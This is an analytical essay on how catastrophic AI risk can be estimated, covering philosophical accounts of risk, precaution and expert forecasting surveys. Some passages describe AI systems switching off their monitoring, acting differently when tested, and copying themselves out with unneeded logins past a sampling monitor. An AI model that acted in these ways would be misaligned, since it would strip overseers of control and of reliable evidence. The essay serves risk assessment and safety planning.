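Modellers have less relevant data for larger disasters. To be catastrophic, an attack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, according to Matthew van der Merwe's 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biology has no database of attacks like those that cybersecurity experts use, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Still, the absence of recent attacks limits how high a reasonable estimate of the risk without AI can be.

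To model ransomware risk, a modeller can start with the crimes that happen without AI and estimate how much AI multiplies them. This method doesn't work for loss of control of AI, because the baseline without AI is zero. The modeller has to estimate the probability without a baseline, as Carlsmith did for the six steps to an AI takeover.

Researchers can measure some of the early steps, such as how often an AI system tries to switch off its monitoring in a test and how often the monitoring catches it. If the system tries in one test in 1,000 and the monitoring misses a tenth of the attempts, an undetected attempt happens once in 10,000 tests. But a system may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a capable one may try hardest when it is least likely to be caught. The two rates would then not be independent, and neither would reliably apply to real use. Someone also still has to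 estimate whether the system could gain lasting power and whether people could stop it.

A model without numbers can still help people choose what to work on. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of catastrophe, including sudden and gradual loss of control, without giving them probabilities. The map shows where a safeguard could interrupt these steps, but not whether the safeguard is worth adopting.

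Touzet and colleagues think the worst outcomes call for more than probability estimates. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine such estimates with firm guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable. They want the same for AI, but engineers can't yet give such guarantees, because a modern AI system's inner workings emerge from training, whereas engineers design a reactor part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

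## Whether a possibility can be a risk without a probability

People who want firm guarantees against the worst AI outcomes treat those outcomes as serious before anyone can say how probable they are. Some philosophers go further and argue that probability is not what makes a possibility a risk. On their accounts, one event can be a greater risk than another that is equally probable and equally bad. If they are right, someone could argue that losing control of AI is a serious risk without defending a P(doom).

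### Two bombs with the same odds

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argued for such a view in 2015 with a story about an evil scientist who hides a bomb in a populated area. In one version, the bomb will explode only if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery, and the odds against that are 14 million to one. In the other, it will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously says a complete sentence in Polish during her next public speech. Pritchard stipulated that the odds against all three happening are also 14 million to one.

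Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly much riskier, because it only takes a few coloured balls falling in a certain way. This is the modal account of risk ("modal" means "concerning what is possible"), which holds that a risk is high if little about the world would have to change for the event to occur. Philosophers describe this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A possible world is "closer" the more it resembles the actual one, and a risk is greater the closer the nearest world in which the bad event happens.

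Suppose everyone on Earth has to enter a lottery, and the organisers torture the winner. As Grossi (2025) points out in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, the modal account has the surprising implication that each player runs a high risk of torture, however many tickets there are.

In *Varieties of Risk* (2020), Ebert, Smith and Durbach asked 105 British people about Pritchard's two bombs. Most of those with a preference would rather face the bomb that depends on the horse, the football and the Queen. But a majority judged the two risks equal, and only about a third agreed with Pritchard that the lottery bomb was riskier. Some may have felt that way because a lottery result is easier to imagine, or because they didn't believe the stated odds. A bookmaker offered the researchers 5,000 to 1 on a football result like the one in the story. If all three events were that unlikely and independent,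 the odds against the non-lottery bomb exploding would be about 125 billion to one.

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, add a legal example. A bus injures a pedestrian, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that street. Suppose instead that all companies run equally many buses there, but the pedestrian testifies that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her, and such witnesses are right 75% of the time. The probability that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her is the same in both cases, yet many people think a court may hold the company liable only if there is a witness. This is better evidence than the bomb example that people care about something besides probability, but that something may be blame and not risk. An insurer betting on which company was responsible would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

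### Events that need no special explanation

Ebert and colleagues propose another alternative, the normic account, on which a risk is high if the event would be normal, meaning it would need little special explanation given the evidence. If your car doesn't start, there has to be a reason, such as a dead battery. If 14, 6, 32, 20, 12 and 41 come up in the lottery, nobody has to explain why those numbers came up. The Queen's sentence of Polish would need explaining, so the lottery bomb is riskier on this account too.

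Both accounts are attractive partly because they support a common way of reasoning. Suppose you could be late for work only if your car broke down or you got stuck in traffic. If each risk is low, it seems natural to conclude that the risk of being late is low. Some regulators ignore every risk below a certain threshold, which makes sense only if ignoring many small risks is safe. Criminal courts reason similarly when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt for each element of a crime. To convict someone of theft, a court in many countries must be sure that the defendant took the property, meant to keep it and didn't have permission.

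This reasoning fails if risk is measured by probability. If a court is 95% sure of each of the three elements, and they are independent, it should be only about 86% sure that the defendant is guilty. On the modal and normic accounts, the risk that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the largest of the individual risks. Ebert and colleagues count this in favour of both accounts, though they accept that the practices may need reform.

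Hirvelä and Paterson object that some unequal risks count as equal on both accounts. Suppose one friend has to buy you a burger if you roll a six, and another has to buy you one if you roll a five or a six. The second friend runs the greater risk of having to pay, but on both accounts the two risks are equal.

### Whatever happens was as risky as possible

Someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s Australian house might wonder about the risk that it contains asbestos. If it does, the closest world with asbestos in the wall is the actual one, and no world can be closer. On the modal account, the risk is then as high as a risk can be, and so is the risk of anything else that in fact happens. Ebert and colleagues object that the person can't judge the risk to be low without first deciding that there is no asbestos. But a person who could decide that wouldn't need to ask about the risk.

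According to O'Sullivan and Mace's *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (2024), Pritchard replies that we should distinguish the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it. You can reasonably judge the risk to be low and be wrong, as with any other fact. Martin Smith, one of Ebert's co-authors, answered in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) that the objection still stands. If a low risk of asbestos implies that there is none, you have good reason to believe the risk is low only if you have good reason to believe there is no asbestos. But in ordinary speech, we can say that the risk is low and add that there might be some asbestos anyway.

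Grossi accepts that whatever happens was as risky as possible and argues that this is less odd than it sounds. If a bullet hits you, you weren't safe from it. If nuclear waste under your garden will kill anyone who lives there for a month, you are at high risk of radiation poisoning whether or not you know about the waste. People do use "risk" this way, especially when they look back on a disaster. But someone drilling into a wall needs to know the risk before finding out what is in the wall, and a government needs to know the risk of a new AI system before deciding whether to allow it.

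Closeness also has no agreed measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is far from clear how to define or measure the distance between possible worlds. The change needed for a few lottery balls to fall differently seems obviously smaller than the change needed for the queen to speak Polish, but it is much less obvious how different the world would have to be for an AI system to deceive its developers for a year. Yang argues that modal accounts of luck, which use the same idea of closeness, reduce to probability.

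The normic account has a similar problem. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a manuscript from 2023, objects that the account replaces a ranking of events with a ranking of how special their explanations are, and no one has supplied either ranking. Strange events may also need no special explanation in strange circumstances, as when a shell lands in a garden during a war.

Hirvelä and Paterson's counterexample to the normic account is dry spaghetti, which breaks into three or more pieces when you bend a stick of it from both ends. Someone who has broken a hundred sticks knows that the next one will do the same, but may still think the result needs explaining. On the normic account, the risk of this kind of break is then low, even though the person knows it will happen. This matters for AI because researchers can learn that a system reliably behaves in some way long before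 they can explain why.

Ebert and colleagues themselves describe a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up. The odds against that are roughly a billion to one, so this bomb is about 70 times less likely to explode than the original lottery bomb. On both the modal and the normic account, the two bombs are equally risky, because one lottery result is as close and as normal as another.

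### Combining the accounts, or keeping several

Hirvelä and Paterson combine probability with closeness. They count all the possible worlds in which an event happens, not just the closest one, and give more weight to the closer ones. Their example has five worlds, including the actual one, with closeness scores of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The scores add up to 3, so each world's weight is its score divided by 3.

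An event that happens only in the two worlds that score 0.7 has a risk of 1.4 ÷ 3, or about 47%. One that happens only in the worlds that score 0.5 and 0.1 has a risk of 0.6 ÷ 3, or 20%. Each event happens in two of the five worlds, so someone who considered the worlds equally likely would give both a probability of 40%.

This repairs several faults. Small risks add up, the billion-to-one bomb is less risky than the 14-million-to-one bomb, and an event that happens need not have had the highest possible risk. The numbers also obey the laws of probability. Hirvelä and Paterson deny that they have simply reinvented probability, because their theory also requires closer worlds to get more weight. The actual world always gets the most weight, and Grossi objects that this makes a bet on a fair die slightly riskier merely because of the number that comes up. Nobody knows how to measure closeness,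 so an analyst who uses the theory has to guess the scores, much as a forecaster has to guess a probability.

Another response is pluralism, the view that "risk" has several legitimate meanings. Ebert and colleagues favour keeping the probabilistic and normic meanings, while Grossi favours keeping the probabilistic and modal ones. Hirvelä and Paterson object that a pluralist has to say when to use each meaning and how to calculate with a mixture of them.

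O'Sullivan and Mace answer the first of these objections with a marathon example. About one runner in 100,000 dies of cardiac arrest. A healthy runner deciding whether to take part would struggle to find the right figure for someone of her age, sex and experience. But she can easily tell that her death would need a special explanation, so O'Sullivan and Mace think the normic account is the most useful one for her.

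By contrast, a city council considering a marathon with 10,000 runners needs to know that the probability of at least one death is about 10% when it decides whether to buy defibrillators. The normic account rates the risk that anyone dies as low, because each runner's death would be abnormal. O'Sullivan and Mace reserve the modal account for facts that nobody has evidence about, such as an undiscovered asteroid on course for Earth. If they are right, AI policy mostly needs probabilities, because governments and large AI companies, like the council, make decisions that affect many people and systems.

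### An AI escape on each account

The following scenario, its numbers and the verdicts on it are illustrative and do not come from these philosophers. A company uses 2,000 AI agents for research. Each has a login that it could use to copy itself to computers outside the company, where nobody could shut it down. In tests, agents have sometimes used logins they were told not to use. The only safeguard is a monitor that checks a random sample of the agents' actions. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping in a given year, independently of the others.

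| Account | Risk that one particular agent escapes | Risk that at least one of the 2,000 escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 0.01% | About 18% |
| Modal | High, because the agent only has to use the login while the monitor is checking something else | Equally high |
| Normic | High on the company's evidence, because agents have misused logins before and a random check misses things | Equally high |
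| Combined | Low, but above 0.01% if the worlds with an escape are closer than most | Higher than for one agent, by an amount that depends on the closeness scores |

Someone outside the company who has heard only that its agents always follow instructions would think an escape needed a special explanation, so the normic risk is low for that person. The modal risk is the same for everyone, because it depends on how the login and the monitor actually work. If an agent does escape this year, the modal risk was as high as possible all along.

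If the company halves the number of agents, the probability of at least one escape falls from about 18% to about 10%, but the risk stays the same on the modal and normic accounts. If the company instead removes the logins, the risk falls on all four accounts, because an agent would have to find another way out and an escape would need more explaining. So the modal and normic accounts are useful for finding a single weak point, but not for measuring the benefit of exposing fewer agents to it.

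A larger question is whether escaped agents could permanently take control from humanity. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that the modal account has to rate this risk as low by definition, because a world transformed by AI is very unlike ours, and that people who worry about AI safety would hardly accept that conclusion. But Pritchard's lottery bomb would also transform the place where it went off, and he still considers the explosion a close possibility. A defender of the modal account can measure closeness by how much would have to change for the disaster to start, however different the world looks afterwards.

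Under that reply, people still have to decide how much would have to change. Someone who thinks one stolen login would be enough will call a takeover close, while someone who thinks it would also take years of failures by governments and companies will call it distant. Largely the same disagreements lead people to give different values of P(doom). The modal account doesn't settle them, so it doesn't avoid the problem of estimating the probability.

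According to the manuscript, choosing by closeness or normalcy can also do harm over time. Suppose two projects each have a 1% chance of disaster, one a familiar disaster that would kill 100 people and the other a bizarre one that would kill 110. A planner who discounts bizarre events enough will keep choosing projects of the second kind, and over many such choices more people will die.

Smith has since given normalcy a smaller role. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* uses it only to decide which possibilities a decision-maker may ignore, and handles the rest with probabilities. This is closer to how people think, but it can still go wrong when there are many cases. If each agent's escape were abnormal enough to ignore, the company could ignore all 2,000 possible escapes, and so ignore the 18% chance that at least one agent gets out.

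### Acting before the science is settled

A regulator may have to decide without a probability it can defend. Hansson argues that it can then be right to act on evidence too weak for science. Scientists put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a new effect exists, which keeps false claims out of textbooks but also leaves out some real effects. In practical decisions, missing a real danger is often a worse mistake than acting on a false alarm. An airline that suspects a serious fault in an engine should delay the flight, even if the engine turns out to be fine.

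Hansson therefore wants policy-makers to have a direct route from data to decisions, alongside the usual route through established science. Scientists would judge the data with the same care but require less proof. This approach has limits, because every new result rests on older science that had to meet the usual standard. If regulators accepted weaker evidence that a chemical is poisonous, they would in principle also have to reconsider much of the underlying biochemistry, which is more than anyone could do.

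Waiting for proof can mean waiting for evidence that no study could provide. Suppose 1,000 people come into contact with a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. Five more of them would get cancer, but the increase would be too small to distinguish from chance. As a rule of thumb, studies of human populations reliably detect only relative increases of about 10% or more. For a disease that kills one person in ten, they could miss a chemical that kills one more in every 100. Yet most proposed thresholds for concern about a risk of death are one in 100,000 or one in a million. Hansson calls this difference an "ethical gap".

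Tests of AI systems have a similar gap. If a system tries to escape on average once in every 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test runs will show no attempt. A company that then runs the system a million times a day should expect about 1,000 attempts daily.

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Rio Declaration of 1992 and European Union law define it to mean that governments may, and often should, take measures against a suspected risk to health or the environment before the evidence is conclusive. The suspicion must have a scientific basis, so an imagined danger doesn't qualify. This definition is narrower than "be cautious", which is how people often understand the principle.

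Other versions of the precautionary principle are stricter. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* discusses Aven's, under which people should either take precautions or not carry out an activity if it could have serious consequences that are scientifically uncertain. Almost any advanced AI project could have such consequences, so this version would cover nearly all of them. The narrower version would cover only those where researchers can give a scientific reason for suspicion.

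### Safety without probabilities

Engineers already protect people against dangers that have no probability because nobody has thought of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of doing so. The first is to remove the hazard. If a factory replaces a flammable material with one that can't burn, it is safe from every kind of spark, including those no one predicted, whereas sprinklers protect it only as long as they work. In the AI scenario, removing the logins is like replacing the material, and the monitor is like the sprinklers.

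Engineers and regulators also add safety margins. Engineers commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect, and food regulators have traditionally allowed people a hundredth of the dose that had no visible effect on animals. An AI company could stop using a system well before it reached the level of ability the company thought dangerous. But engineers can measure the load on a bridge in tonnes, while nobody has a comparable unit for how close an AI system is to being able to escape.

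The last method is to have several barriers, preferably ones that fail for different reasons. Engineers learned from the *Titanic* that strengthening the first barriers doesn't help much if people then neglect the last one, in that case the lifeboats. An AI company that trusts its training methods could make the same mistake by not planning how to shut down a system that has already escaped.

None of these methods requires a probability, but each costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on safety. A factory, for example, could always add another sprinkler. So the methods work best when the protection is cheap or guards against many dangers at once.

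### Preparing for the worst case

A person can choose without probabilities by using the maximin rule, which is to pick the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls used maximin to argue about justice. He imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it or how likely each position was. He thought they would choose the rules under which the worst-off members did best.

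The economist John Harsanyi had already considered a similar choice and reached a different answer. Suppose that in one society a fifth of the people have a well-being of 10 and everyone else has 100, while in another everyone has 20. Maximin favours the second society because its worst-off people have 20 rather than 10. Harsanyi assumed that people would know they had a 20% chance of being in the worse-off fifth. They would then choose the first society, because its average well-being is 82.

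The two disagree because Rawls supposes that people know nothing about the probabilities. We are rarely that ignorant about AI. Even people who reject every published P(doom) know something about how systems behave and which safeguards have failed, and they can express part of that knowledge as an interval of probabilities. Maximin makes no use of it. Someone following maximin would refuse a medicine with large benefits because of a one in a trillion chance of disaster, as long as the worst case without the medicine was less bad.

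The rule also can't rank options that have the same worst outcome. If advanced AI could end humanity, and so could a pandemic that only advanced AI would have stopped, maximin gives no reason to choose between building it and not building it. Anyone who relies on worst cases therefore has to decide which ones to take seriously.

### If anything is possible

A sceptic can say that anything might happen, and that for every imaginable disaster there is an imaginable benefit. Hansson discusses this argument in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), an article about nanotechnology. At the time, critics warned that self-replicating machines might replace humanity, while some enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to revive frozen people. Neither side knew whether anyone could build the machines.

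Hansson calls this kind of reasoning a "mere possibility argument". People who use it argue that we shouldn't develop a technology because it can lead to something terrible, or that we should because it can lead to something wonderful. Such an argument isn't always bad. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. We have no reason to think the pistol is loaded, but it would still be sensible to tell him to stop because it might be.

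The warning is convincing because he would lose nothing by putting the pistol down. Most choices require giving something up, and people can invent endless mere possibilities. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, but so could the alternatives, so this possibility doesn't help us choose. Hansson offers two tests for finding the possibilities that deserve attention.

An argument that appeals to a possible effect fails the test of alternative effects if an opposite effect is at least as plausible and at least as important. For example, armies might use flying robots the size of insects to attack people. They might also use them to gather intelligence, which could prevent wars if each side could see what the other was doing. If the second effect is at least as plausible and important as the first, the argument against the robots fails, though it doesn't follow that anyone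 should build them.

The test of alternative causes is whether the same effect is just as plausible without the technology. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but any useful technology could do that, including whatever people would develop instead. Hansson therefore doesn't think this is a good argument against nanotechnology in particular. The test also applies to promised benefits. Nanotechnology might one day make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology. Without a credible outline of how nanotechnology would do this, the possibility is at most a reason to support research in general.

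The claim that an AI might decide to kill everyone fails the first test, because it might also decide to save everyone. The argument is stronger when it includes a mechanism, such as Carlsmith's, in which AI systems seek power because it helps them achieve their objectives. This danger is specific to a certain kind of technology, since a spreadsheet, for example, has no objectives. There is also no equally general reason for such a system to protect people. A sceptic can answer that companies train their systems to be helpful and to accept correction, which is a mechanism that works in the opposite direction. The two sides can then investigate which tendency is stronger in the systems people actually build.

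Hansson's tests can count against either side. He warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, and against picking the ones that suit the view we already hold. Someone who says that AI might cure cancer but dismisses takeover as speculation makes the second mistake, and so does someone who does the reverse. Under these tests, a mere possibility also can't cancel out real evidence. For example, saying that monitoring might work next time doesn't rebut the evidence that it has failed in many realistic trials.

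Hansson's tests do rely on probability to some extent, since calling one effect "at least as plausible" as another compares how likely they are. But Hansson denies that the tests require people to recast their arguments in terms of plausibility. The tests also let people treat two effects alike when they can't tell which is more plausible. People can often make such a comparison, or recognise that they can't, even when they would have no idea whether to put a probability at 1% or 10%.

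### What makes an AI danger serious

A danger begins to look serious when someone can break it into steps that others can check. The claim that an agent could copy itself to outside computers using a login it doesn't need is much easier to investigate than the claim that AI could take over, because a company can find out which agents have such logins and whether the monitor would detect the attempt.

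Observations of the early steps then matter more than further argument. If agents misuse logins in tests, an escape no longer depends on behaviour that no one has seen from them. This is evidence of greater risk on all three accounts, though they define risk differently. Less would have to change for an escape to happen on the modal account, an escape would need less explaining on the normic account, and someone who prefers probabilities should raise their estimate of an escape. The evidence is stronger if the test resembled real use and the agents behaved the same way when the researchers changed irrelevant details.

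Evidence about safeguards matters as much as evidence about the AI. An agent that often tries to escape from a system with several independent barriers may be less dangerous than one that rarely tries but faces a single monitor.

Hansson also lists features that mark an uncertain danger as serious: it is new, it has no limits in space or time, and it interferes with complex systems that are in balance. An AI that could copy itself across the internet would have the first two, and might have the third if it disrupted financial markets or power grids. These features suggest that past experience is a poor guide and that people might not be able to contain the damage. Both are reasons to investigate early, although they don't show that the danger is likely.

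The lack of a proof that a danger is impossible adds very little, because nobody has such a proof for most imaginary disasters either.

How much evidence is enough depends on the decision, as it does with rough probabilities. A few worrying test results are a good reason for a company to remove logins that its agents don't need, because it loses almost nothing if the worry is mistaken. People who want to stop AI research worldwide need stronger evidence, both that the danger is real and that stopping would reduce it.

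## What expert estimates of AI catastrophe measure

To use an expert survey on AI catastrophe in a risk assessment, an assessor needs to know what event the experts had in mind, how bad it would be, by what date it would happen, and what they assumed people would do to prevent it. Most surveys specify one or two of these and leave the rest to each respondent.

### How wording and averaging change the answer

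AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences, and 2,778 of them answered in 2023. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

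Both averages come from the same 1,321 answers. Some respondents gave high numbers, which raise the mean but not the median. The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. Someone who trusted every respondent equally and had to make one decision would use the mean, as in the example of the two urns. A newspaper could correctly report either number, but readers would get very different impressions depending on which it chose.

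The question also had no date and combined two outcomes. If AI systems permanently controlled a world where people lived in comfort, that might count as disempowerment even though nobody had died. Another version asked about the next 100 years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean answer of 14.4%. A third asked respondents to suppose that AI could outperform humans on all tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Someone who doubts that anyone will build such AI this century could answer 10% to the third version and 1% to the one about the next 100 years without contradicting themselves.

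*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey in which the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the first question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range. But the audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded", people picked a range instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed. Nobody can tell how much each of these changes affected the median.

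P(doom) figures from individuals are even harder to compare. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", and others include the collapse of civilisation (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute specified more of these details in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It defined extinction as AI reducing the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of all people within five years. The 169 participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

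| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports moderate evidence against the idea that they still disagreed because they hadn't engaged with the other side's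 arguments or hadn't understood them.

Sceptics in the tournament argued, among other things, that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. This is a much stronger reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction than to doubt that it could take power. So the superforecasters' 0.38% is not an estimate of the chance of an AI takeover.

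Participants who gave low probabilities could still think AI deserved attention. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded.

Experts may also agree because they started from the same published number, as titotal warns. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. Language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 models, with a median of 10.0% and the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more than human experts do, but they learned from much of the same text, so their agreement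 is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had each investigated the question independently.

### What later forecasts showed

By September 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on language-model benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

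These results favour the experts on the speed of AI progress, but they are weak evidence about extinction. The four outcomes all reflect the same rapid improvement, so they are closer to one test than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks.

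After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. So most of the disagreement is about what would happen once AGI existed, and better forecasts of AI progress would not resolve it.

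The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is only about four percentage points a year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

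In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe for different speeds of progress, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers.

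| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% estimate for 2100 assumes rapid progress, yet it is slightly lower than the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. The two groups consist of different people, so we can't conclude that experts have become less worried. But nothing in these answers suggests that four years of surprisingly fast progress have raised the typical expert's estimate.

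### The 2026 Delphi study

Another group of experts gave much higher numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously and could revise their answers between rounds, as is usual in a Delphi study. They rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

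For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm the risk might cause over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
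| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new protections against AI risks, and once for a world with "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by September 2030 under business as usual. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

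| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for the 21.5% average. The interval indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If such experts share a mistaken view of AI, the true risk could be far outside the interval.

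Unlike the tournament, the study gives estimates for several sizes of harm and for two sets of assumptions about safeguards, both of which are useful in a risk assessment. A break-even calculation also needs a figure like the drop from 21.5% to 12%, but can use it only if we know what produced it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic measures short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The drop is therefore an average effect of unspecified policies, and a government can't use it to calculate whether a particular policy is worth its cost.

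The catastrophic level also combines very different outcomes. At the threshold, $100 billion counts the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Governments in rich countries routinely spend far more than that to prevent a death. Saeri and colleagues note that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level, because they raised the catastrophic threshold for financial losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the scale and left a gap below it.

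The experts may also have disagreed about what to compare AI with. One asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm that wouldn't happen without AI, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work. Those patients are less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that they wouldn't get anyway, replacing the formula might save few of them. A commenter on *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a post announcing the study, wondered whether AI had increased these risks or had just become part of everything connected with them.

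The MIT team's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says most established frameworks for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Saeri and colleagues use the 10% line more cautiously, to compare the risks, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. They also say the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

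### Why the estimates differ so much

The tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the higher figure and over 2,000 times the lower one. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths, while the tournament set it at about 800 million.

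LEAP asked one panel about both very large and much smaller disasters, which shows how much the threshold can matter. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, though this is approximate because both figures are medians.

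| Panel | What AI would have to cause | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% |
| Tournament AI experts | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.35% |
| LEAP experts | Deaths of more than 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) to 1% (rapid) |
| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one event | 2031 | About 16% |
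| Delphi experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

Lowering the threshold made the LEAP estimate between 16 and about 200 times higher, depending on the speed of progress. The definition alone could therefore explain the whole 60-fold difference between the estimates of the Delphi experts and the tournament's experts.

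Even so, the 21.5% is surprisingly high. A disaster that killed a million people would easily meet LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, and the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks, so we might expect Delphi experts who shared the LEAP experts' views to give less than 16%. The figure may be higher partly because the Delphi experts could count harms with no death toll or price, such as a global loss of privacy, and could add up losses from many incidents over five years. Fraud that cost $20 billion a year would total $100 billion over that period, even if no single incident qualified under LEAP's definition.

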